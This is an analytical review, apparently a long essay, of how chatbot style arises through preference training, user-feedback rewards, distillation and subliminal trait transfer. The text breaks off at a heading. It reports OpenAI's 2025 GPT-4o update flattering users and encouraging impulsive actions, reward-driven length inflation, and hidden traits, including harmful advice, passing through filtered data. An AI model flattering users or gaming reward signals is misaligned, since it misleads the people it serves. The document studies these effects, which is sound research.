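The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, and training on that preference more than doubled the length of the policy's answers. The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before and after training were similar enough in length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 85%. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to gain reward by writing more.

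The stronger penalty is also a rough test of the formula. Singhal and colleagues raised its weight from 0.04 to 0.12, which lowers β from 25 to about 8. The average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, consistent with the formula. But Stack answers shrank only from 257 to 250, and RLCD answers grew from 94 to 97.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. A panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models compared the new answers with answers from before training. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons, and the one trained with the reward model won 58%. In the same order, the figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

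The judges may have liked long answers, as the paper suggests, but that can't fully explain why the length-trained policy did well. On WebGPT, it won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight drafts from the untrained policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. Some of the extra length may well have been useful.

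In the paper's first version, Singhal and colleagues cautioned that the results might not apply to larger, closed models trained on better preference data. Later work on newer open models found that answers still grow longer, but that adjusting the reward can prevent this. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to account for length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

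Length bias depends on the training method as well as the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared several methods using ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers had tried to remove its length bias. DPO and its variant SimPO, which use the scores to label answers as chosen or rejected, produced more length bias than methods that trained directly on the scores. A pair records which answer scored higher but not by how much, so turning scores into pairs may bring back a bias that the scores had largely lost.

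### When users supply the reward

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are then judging answers to their own beliefs. They haven't tested this. Chatbot users also write the prompts whose answers they react to, and two companies have described what happened when they trained on such reactions.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

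In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The formula shows how such a change could make a trait more common instead of rarer. Suppose the main signal has a reward gap of −0.1 for an ingratiating tone, and user feedback has a gap of +0.5. A mixture of 80% main signal and 20% user feedback then has a gap of +0.02. At β = 20, the main signal alone would reduce the tone from 10% of answers to 1.5%, while the mixture would increase it to 14%. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published no rewards or weights.

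OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' reactions.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that thumbs-up ratings caused the change in behavior. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said that several updates, including ones to memory and fresher data, may each have contributed. It didn't report training the model with and without the new reward, or measuring sycophancy before and after. The account also groups flattery with the endorsement of harmful ideas, so it's unclear how much of the change was purely in tone. The feedback came from users, so the episode provides little evidence about the preferences of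 paid raters.

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and varied only the weight on the hearts reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

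Hearts became 9.7% more frequent with the moderate weight and 28% with the high one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the heart reward had little correlation with length.

The models trained with the heart reward also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The word appeared in 0.72% of answers from the version without the heart reward, 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the high weight. In some conversations where the user was typing gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye in every reply.

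The covariance theorem correctly predicts the direction of the change, but the simple odds formula overestimates its size. The moderate weight multiplied the odds of "bye" by 2.8. If the exponent grew in proportion to the weight, tripling the weight would cube that factor and put "bye" in about 14% of answers, five times the actual rate. Meta's method differed from the ideal optimization that the formula assumes. It repeatedly trained the model on the best of four sampled answers, with a KL penalty, and the helpfulness reward may have penalized farewells mid-conversation.

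## How much of a model's style comes from ratings

Meta's experiment showed that a reward learned from users can change how a chatbot writes. Most of the habits people recognize in chatbot prose haven't been tested this way. Commentators often blame the raters, but a model can also pick up habits from its pretraining text, the example answers used in SFT, its developers' decisions and other models' output. These explanations differ in when a habit should appear.

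| Source of the habit | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text, such as old books, advertising or Markdown files | The base model already has the habit |
| Example answers | It appears after SFT, before any preference training |
| Ratings | It grows during preference training, by an amount that depends on the preference data |
| Developers' choices | It changes suddenly between releases |
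| Earlier models' output | Models trained only on text from before chatbots don't have it |

The best way to test whether ratings cause a stylistic habit is to train the same starting model on different preference data, as Zhang and colleagues did with lists and bold text. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before and after each training stage, takes less compute but only shows when a habit appeared. If the habit grows during preference training, human raters may have liked it, an LLM judge may have scored it higher, or it may have appeared alongside something else they rated highly. The timing of a habit's appearance across releases is even weaker evidence, because companies change many things at once.

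### The em dash

Frequent em dash use is a well-known habit of language models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. A second version of the prompt added an instruction to write flowing prose with no Markdown, headings, bullet points, bold text or lists.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With Markdown forbidden |
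|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, but they ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 is within the human range.

Freeburg also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. The instruct version produced none in 9,241 words. In this model, the only one Freeburg tested at both stages, the training after pretraining reduced the use of em dashes.

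Freeburg attributes models' use of em dashes to both training data and ratings. In this account, models learn from Markdown-heavy web pages that dashes mark boundaries, such as the start of a list item. The em dash has no function in Markdown, but it is the only dash that also belongs in ordinary prose, so models still use it when a prompt forbids formatting. Raters, many of them technical workers, then find prose with em dashes precise and articulate, and RLHF amplifies the habit.

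The measurements don't establish either part of the theory. GPT-4.1 kept using dashes when the prompt ruled out Markdown, but the same would happen if its dashes had nothing to do with Markdown. The same prompt, which didn't mention dashes, nearly eliminated them in Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That suggests some link with formatting, but it contradicts the idea that dashes persist when formatting is banned. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to falsify, since a high rate of dashes counts as amplification by RLHF and a low rate as suppression.

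Nobody in the study compared versions of a text with and without em dashes. Freeburg infers raters' influence from the differences between companies, assuming that all twelve models learned from similar text. But the companies' pretraining text, example answers and other training methods may all differ, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the base versions of these models for comparison. A fairly easy direct test would be to replace the dashes in a few hundred answers with commas or full stops and have raters and reward models compare the two versions.

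The main rival explanation is pretraining text. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke doubts that models simply copy ordinary English and points to digitized books from the nineteenth century, when the em dash was most popular. The timing is consistent with this. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, companies were looking for more training data between 2022 and 2024, and people began noticing the dashes around 2024. But old books would not explain why GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1, unless OpenAI stopped training on them.

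OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Theo Von that the company had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. If so, OpenAI chose the dashes deliberately, in response to people's preferences. It is unclear from his remark how OpenAI added them. The company may have edited example answers, or noticed that a reward favoured dashes and left the reward unchanged.

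Altman later announced that ChatGPT would finally obey users who asked it not to use em dashes, although Gizmodo pointed out that this didn't reduce its default use of them. GPT-5.4's low rate shows that developers can evidently reduce the default too. It is still unknown whether raters helped to start the habit.

### What people ask for

Some of what looks like a chatbot's style may come from the questions users ask. Pretraining text includes fiction, code and forum chatter, but users mostly want explanations, and people also use more headings and lists when they explain things. Mahapatra (2026) calls this context shift in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* and adds that a heading makes further headings more likely, so an answer that starts out structured tends to stay structured.

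Mahapatra gave 13 models 15 essay-type prompts, counted 24 stylistic features in the answers, and compared how often each appeared there and in a large sample of training text. On average across the models, headings were 169 times as frequent in the answers as in the training text, and "in conclusion" was 50 times as frequent.

Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF are not the cause, because four pairs of base and instruct models showed no statistically significant difference (all p > 0.25). However, the average ratio rose in three of the four pairs: from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral 7B, from 4.0 to 10.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 8.1 to 104.6 for OLMo 1B. It fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 12.4 to 10.6. The tests are too weak to show that training had no effect, since even the thirteenfold increase for OLMo 1B was not statistically significant.

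A single feature can also dominate these averages. OLMo's instruct model used headings about 2,100 times as often as its training text, which accounts for about 87 of the 104.6 average. Headings were so rare in that text that almost any use of them would give a huge ratio.

Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, had the highest ratio for "delve into", using the phrase 178 times as often as the baseline text. Ratings of its own answers can't explain this, because it hadn't received any. The cause might be context shift, or chatbot text might already have been in its pretraining data, since the model dates from 2024. Pythia-410M, which was trained on a dataset published in 2020, before ChatGPT, had an average ratio of only 1.1. We would expect this if later models had learned from chatbot text, but Pythia is also by far the smallest model in the comparison.

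The study even finds that models underuse em dashes, averaging 18% of the baseline rate. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 129% of the baseline, or about 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Freeburg counted 4.16 per 1,000 words for the same model. These figures differ about eightfold even though dashes are easy to count, which is a reason to be careful with all such figures.

As a remedy, Mahapatra proposes rewarding a model for less predictable text during pretraining. In a small model, the strongest version of this reward raised the average ratio to 0.78, from 0.63 without the reward. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 48 to 787.

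### "Not X but Y"

Another well-known habit is to reject one description to assert a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In the preprint *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) attributes this habit to promotional writing on the web and, above all, to RLHF, on the theory that raters like emphatic phrasing. Boggia admits to having inferred the role of RLHF from Juzek and Ward's work on single words. The study doesn't compare base models with instruct models.

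It does compare three Claude models with human writers in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. With seven genres tested, either difference could be due to chance, and the human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and others of their eras. If the pattern is real, it fits poorly with the rating explanation, because raters usually judge answers to questions.

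Boggia also tried several ways of reducing the habit in Italian, where the models used it heavily:

| Method | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Keeping the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
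| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |

SFT pushed the rate of the construction below that of human writers, which is about 12 to 14. Boggia had trained an adapter, a small set of added weights whose influence can be scaled up or down. With the adapter at three-quarters strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, close to the human rate. But at one-quarter strength, the construction was more common in promotional texts than before (96.0, up from 68.5). These are small pilots, and Boggia checked only informally whether the adapter changed the meaning of the texts.

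The results show that a few hundred example answers can override a habit. They don't show where the habit came from, and the failure of DPO on such a small dataset doesn't rule out the ratings used to train commercial models as a cause.

Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages gives better evidence. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", *bushi X, ershi Y*, in five families of open models. The construction became more frequent from the base model to the SFT model in all five families, and rose again after DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In the preference data for those two, chosen answers were 15% and 27% more likely, respectively, than rejected ones to contain it.

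The rating explanation predicts this pattern, but the amounts are small. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used the construction at most about half as often as the human reference texts, which had 0.94 uses per 10,000 Chinese characters. Five commercial models had between 2.4 and 8.7 uses per 10,000. Something in the commercial models' training must have a much stronger effect than anything in these open recipes.

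The same gap appears in English. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones and counted how often "rather than" appeared. For papers from 2019, the human originals used it 0.11 times per 1,000 words, GPT-4o 0.08 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times. Three recent Claude models, tested on a smaller set, used it 0.72 to 0.89 times. Tülu 3 8B used it 0.04 times after SFT, 0.09 after DPO and 0.04 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

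Raters seem to prefer answers that contain "rather than". In two datasets of human ratings, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, answers with the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen, with length held constant. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those are reward gaps of about 0.3 and 0.2. The answers may have differed in other ways, so Zamaraeva and colleagues also gave four reward models single sentences from research papers. In 67–71% of cases, the models scored the original sentence above a version that replaced the contrast with an equally long clause.

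Ratings may also miss how tiresome the phrase becomes with repetition. Two of the researchers marked uses that annoyed them, without knowing where each came from. In papers from 2026, only 11.5% of the uses annoyed one researcher and 8.3% annoyed the other, but those papers contain eight uses on average, so roughly half of the papers would annoy each reader at least once. A rater who compares two short answers might see the phrase only once and like it.

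However, raters' taste alone can't explain the timing, because GPT-4o had also been through preference training and hardly used the phrase. Companies may since have increased the optimization pressure or changed what they reward. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that training models to be honest and calibrated plays a part, because rejecting a stronger claim is an easy way to sound careful. In UltraFeedback, models were given randomly assigned instructions, and telling them to be honest raised the odds of using "rather than" by 15% compared with telling them to be helpful. The instruction had a real but small effect, and the models date from 2023.

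Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that could settle the role of preference data, but nobody has yet reported running it. The experiment would start from one SFT model, add the construction to, or remove it from, otherwise matched preference pairs, and repeat the training several times with everything else held fixed.

### Fading habits and growing ones

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), from the marketing agency Graphite, has the broadest counts across recent releases. It compares 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, and well-known chatbot words such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often. But it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as the human writers, which agrees with what Zamaraeva and colleagues found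 in research papers.

Claude changed even more abruptly. Graphite's October update of *AI Tells* (2026) found that Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people, and that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, used them 99% less often. Yet the number of words and phrases that Claude used at least twice as often as people fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. "Is genuinely" was 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5, while "can help you" was eight times as common in Opus 5.5.

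A deliberate correction is the most likely reason em dash use fell so sharply, since raters' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much between two releases. Many people complain about the em dash, and it is easy to correct because a script can count a single character. Contrasts are harder to remove because they take many forms. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol revise its papers, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while the form "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77.

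## How generated text passes one model's style to another

A model can pass on a stylistic habit it learned from human ratings when developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train other models on its answers.

### Why fine-tuning copies style

SFT trains the student to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. The loss, which *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives in its standard form, adds up the following quantity over every token in the answer:

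−log(student's probability of the token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

A student model trained on bulleted advice about removing a wine stain learns to predict the introduction, the bullets and the closing sentence as well as the instructions, because training gives a hyphen the same weight as the word "salt".

Style can make up most of what the student learns. Each training step raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gives it. Suppose the student gives 90% to "cloth" after "Press a clean", but only 5% to a bullet at the start of the first instruction. Training then raises the bullet's score 9.5 times as much as the score of "cloth" (0.95 against 0.10). A student that can already explain how to treat a stain therefore learns mainly the teacher's layout from this answer.

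In the ideal case, SFT reproduces a trait at the teacher's rate. Suppose the teacher opens 60% of its answers with "Sure". A student that does so with probability q has an average loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q) on that choice, which is lowest when q is 0.6. Training on a reward that favours a trait multiplies the trait's odds, whereas the SFT loss increases if the student exceeds the teacher's rate.

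A student model can also learn from a teacher without copying its prose. In one method from *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the teacher writes physics problems with checkable answers, and the student trains on them with reinforcement learning. The paper argues that this passes on the teacher's knowledge without directly transferring its reasoning style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the two models write each training answer together, with the teacher supplying the tokens that carry the reasoning and the student supplying the "style tokens" between them.

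### Six pairs of teacher and student

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) conducted an early systematic study of what student models inherit from the models that generate their training data. They had LLaMa2-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B answer the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. They then trained LLaMa2-7B, LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B on each set of answers, so in two of the six combinations a model learned from its own output.

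The table shows averages over the models' answers to 100 other prompts. The Gunning-Fog index uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. The last column measures how varied the vocabulary is.

| Student | Teacher | Tokens | Gunning-Fog | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | none | 197 | 12.86 | 56.4 |
| LLaMa2-7B | itself | 191 | 12.67 | 63.5 |
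| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral | 330 | 13.76 | 55.8 |
| Mixtral | none | 148 | 13.79 | 55.5 |
| Mixtral | itself | 134 | 14.61 | 64.4 |
| Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 346 | 12.85 | 56.2 |

The two models nearly swapped reading difficulty scores, as expected in the ideal case. LLaMa2-7B's score rose from 12.86 to 13.76 after training on Mixtral's answers, and Mixtral's fell from 13.79 to 12.85 after training on LLaMa2-7B's.

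Length changed very differently. Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length and ended up much longer than its teacher's. LLaMa2-7B's answers grew by 68%, although its teacher wrote shorter answers than it did. LLaMa2-13B's answers grew from 199 tokens to 257 with one teacher and 285 with the other. Shimabucoro and colleagues note that students don't always become more like their teachers.

Unusually long training answers can't explain the lengthening, because LLaMa2-7B trained on the same data as Mixtral and stayed at 191 tokens. The lengthening happened only when the teacher and student were different models. Such a student may learn to elaborate as the teacher does but not when to stop, since each training answer ends only once. These results show that synthetic data can greatly change a student's style without making it match the teacher's.

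### Steering a trait by choosing examples

Shimabucoro and colleagues also changed traits on purpose, using a method they call active inheritance. They collected several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the most of some measurable trait, and fine-tuned the student on the answers they kept. This is best-of-N with a simple measurement in place of a reward model. To separate the effect of selection from that of the data, they trained other students on answers picked at random from the same candidates.

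Here are the results when LLaMa2-7B wrote ten candidates per prompt:

| Trait and student | Before | Random answers | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, LLaMa2-7B | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Tokens, Mixtral | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Vocabulary, LLaMa2-7B | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Vocabulary, Mixtral | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |

Selection clearly worked for vocabulary, and keeping the least toxic answers also reduced toxicity. Most of Mixtral's increase in length came with the random answers, and choosing the longest added only 23 tokens. When the candidates came from five different models, LLaMa2-7B wrote shorter answers after training on the longest candidates (326 tokens) than after training on random ones (344). The paper's headline figure, a gain in length of up to 116%, compares student models with their state before any training, so it mostly reflects the change of data.

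A developer who filters a teacher's answers with a biased reward model can steer a trait this way without meaning to.

### The teacher's style against the student's own

Replacing human-written examples with model-written ones changes a training set considerably. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had language models answer questions from a dataset that already contained human answers. The models' answers were on average about three times as long as the human ones (243 against 79), and their vocabulary grew more slowly as the amount of text increased.

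In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of teacher matters. They fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could then tell the two models' answers apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%, when guessing would give 50%.

In the second experiment, both students started as the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. One trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the other trained on answers to the same prompts from Gemma 2 9B Instruct. A classifier told them apart 98.9% of the time. So in models of this size, a student's recognizable style depends far more on the fine-tuning text than on the base model.

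The 98.9% figure shows that the two students differ, but not that each one resembles its own teacher. Showing that requires training a classifier on the teachers' text and testing it on the students'.

### What makes a model recognizable

Before looking for a teacher's signature in a student, it helps to know what such a signature consists of. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to say which of five chatbots (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek from 2024) had written an answer. They then repeated the exercise with altered text:

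| What the classifier reads | Correct |
|---|---|
| Complete answers | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Markdown only, with all other text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Random guessing would identify the right model 20% of the time. Word choice alone identifies the source of most answers, and formatting does too, though less reliably. Base models differ little in their formatting. The Markdown-only classifier scored 38.5% on text from four base models, where guessing would score 25%, so chatbots evidently acquire this part of their style after pretraining.

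The signature survives translation, so it can't consist only of particular English words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the answers also differ in meaning. In their comparison, ChatGPT tended to explain at length and add background, while Claude kept to the main points. Some of these differences are in content rather than style, but a student model trained on the answers will learn them too.

### Finding the teacher in the student's text

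In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on summaries, answers and explanations from one of five larger models. Measuring how similar a student's text was to each teacher's was almost no help in identifying the teacher, nor was checking which teacher gave the student's text the highest probability.

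Grammar identified the teacher more accurately than wording did. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a crucial role in" and "the final step of" both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They found the 50 most common four-word patterns, trained a simple classifier on how the teachers used them, and applied it to the students. Averaged over seven datasets, it identified the right teacher 60% of the time, compared with 54% for a classifier based on words and short phrases and 20% for random guessing.

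The grammatical patterns beat the phrases on six of the seven datasets, but by only two or three percentage points on three of those six. Grammar probably has an advantage because phrases depend more on the topic. A student model summarizing a medical paper has to use the paper's vocabulary, but it can arrange its sentences as its teacher would.

All of these students came straight from fine-tuning, whereas a released model has usually been through further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method for released models. The method counts patterns of three to five parts of speech in each candidate teacher's answers and averages the counts to make a profile. It drops the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates, then measures how close the student's answers are to each profile.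 Finally, it corrects for how close the other candidates are to that profile, because a model with a bland style tends to resemble all the others.

The researchers tested twelve public models that other groups had made by further training models already trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. For ten of the twelve, the further training used no more of R1's answers. From text alone, the method picked R1 out of ten candidate teachers for all twelve, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. It also correctly ruled out R1 as a teacher for the two models from before the R1 training. Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier identified R1 for nine of the twelve on mathematics and only one on conversation.

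The method still works on text without format markers, so the signature must include more than bullets and headings, although a list item may keep its clipped grammar after losing its bullet. Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public training sequences with five teachers. In all 13, the teacher's signature appeared during SFT and remained detectable through later preference training and reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore run its own preference training on a student and still release a model whose sentences resemble the teacher's.

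Identifying the teacher was much harder when the candidates included closely related models, and further SFT sometimes made an earlier teacher impossible to recover. Deliberate imitation can also mislead attribution. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite news summaries in the style of a chosen chatbot, and it fooled classifiers 70.2% of the time.

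### Family trees built from phrases

*Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry*, a blog post, describes a tool that draws family trees of language models. Sam Paech, who runs a creative-writing benchmark, built it. The tool collects the phrases that each model overuses in fiction, then passes them to software that biologists use to reconstruct evolution. On its tree, the earlier version of DeepSeek's R1 was near OpenAI's models, but a new version was near Google's. The post's explanation is that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini for its synthetic data.

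That may be right. Comparing two versions of one model is more informative than comparing unrelated models, because the older version provides a baseline. But DeepSeek could have changed other parts of its training at the same time. A new collection of web text that both companies had gathered, for example, could produce the same result in the tree as a new teacher.

Models can use similar phrases because they share a common source. The post notes that many models now name their fantasy characters "Elara". Once most models do this, the name is no longer strong evidence of which model learned from which. Evolutionary trees also suit species better than models, since a student model can have several teachers and a later model can learn from an earlier one on a distant branch.

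Similarity between two models' answers also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues removed one model at a time from their classifier's options and recorded which remaining models the classifier attributed that model's answers to. When they removed Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which might suggest that Grok had learned from ChatGPT. But when they removed ChatGPT, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic data. It is much more likely that Phi-4 learned from text like ChatGPT's than the reverse.

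Two models can also be separated on a tree without having had different teachers. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were trained from scratch under controlled conditions, the learning rate and even the random seed contributed to their signatures.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these cases, the trait is visible in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through text that doesn't visibly contain it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs made up entirely of numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. This student model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher that hadn't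 been told it loved owls, did not.

The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher generated computer code instead of numbers. It occurred with a teacher that gave harmful advice, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. Among the OpenAI models, the effect transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think started from the same checkpoint.

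Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. A simplified version goes as follows. Let Δ be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights that it shares with the student. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into the resulting change in output on the training text. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

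Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. The argument doesn't depend on what the text is about. But if the student starts with different weights, the gap between the two models' outputs is no longer JΔ, and the argument fails.

The theorem covers one small step toward a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl teacher had the same weights as the student and a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a prompt such as "you love owls" acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector because this helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Preferences that the researchers could not induce by adding such a vector, including those for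 raccoons and frogs, also failed to transfer.

A shared start turns out to be very helpful rather than strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
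|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Some of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% remained in OLMo. Earlier experiments with larger chat models had also found that destroying the order of the numbers removed most of the effect.

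Training settings also affect how strongly a student model picks up its teacher's traits. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students named the cat 87% of the time when only a minimal adapter was trained, compared with 3% when all the weights could change. Adding more distinct sequences also strengthened the effect. The adapter result is unwelcome because developers often use adapters to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model.

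### How subliminal learning differs from copying style

Ordinary copying of style doesn't require the student and teacher to start from the same model. Wadhwa and colleagues' GPT-2 students picked up sentence patterns from Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and Sun and colleagues' Qwen students became easy to tell apart after learning from Llama and Gemma. Stylistic features such as bullets and sentence patterns are in the text itself, so any model that trains on it can learn them.

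Deleting every answer with a bulleted list removes the examples from which a student model would learn to write lists. But the student could still pick up a preference for lists subliminally from the remaining answers if it is closely related to the teacher. The two often are closely related, since companies commonly train a model on the output of an earlier version or of a sibling model.

In practice, it can be hard to tell ordinary copying from transfer that leaves no readable trace in the text. In experiments that Feng and colleagues review, a teacher model with a hidden preference answered ordinary questions, and the researchers deleted all answers that seemed to reveal it. The preference still passed to students from other model families. Follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often identify by reading, so this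 was ordinary copying that the filter had missed.

It is unclear how much subliminal learning contributes to chatbot style. Most experiments test whether a student model picks up its teacher's favourite animal, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge is a simple trait, according to a summary by Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters passed between copies of a Qwen model, raising accuracy from about 27% to as much as 60%, but that a student from another family, Nemotron, gained nothing. *On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models* reports the result closest to a stylistic trait, with number sequences partly transmitting how varied a model's word choices were. Copying of visible features is enough to explain how traits such as length and the use of lists spread, because nearly every answer a teacher writes displays them.

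### From a rater's preference to a student

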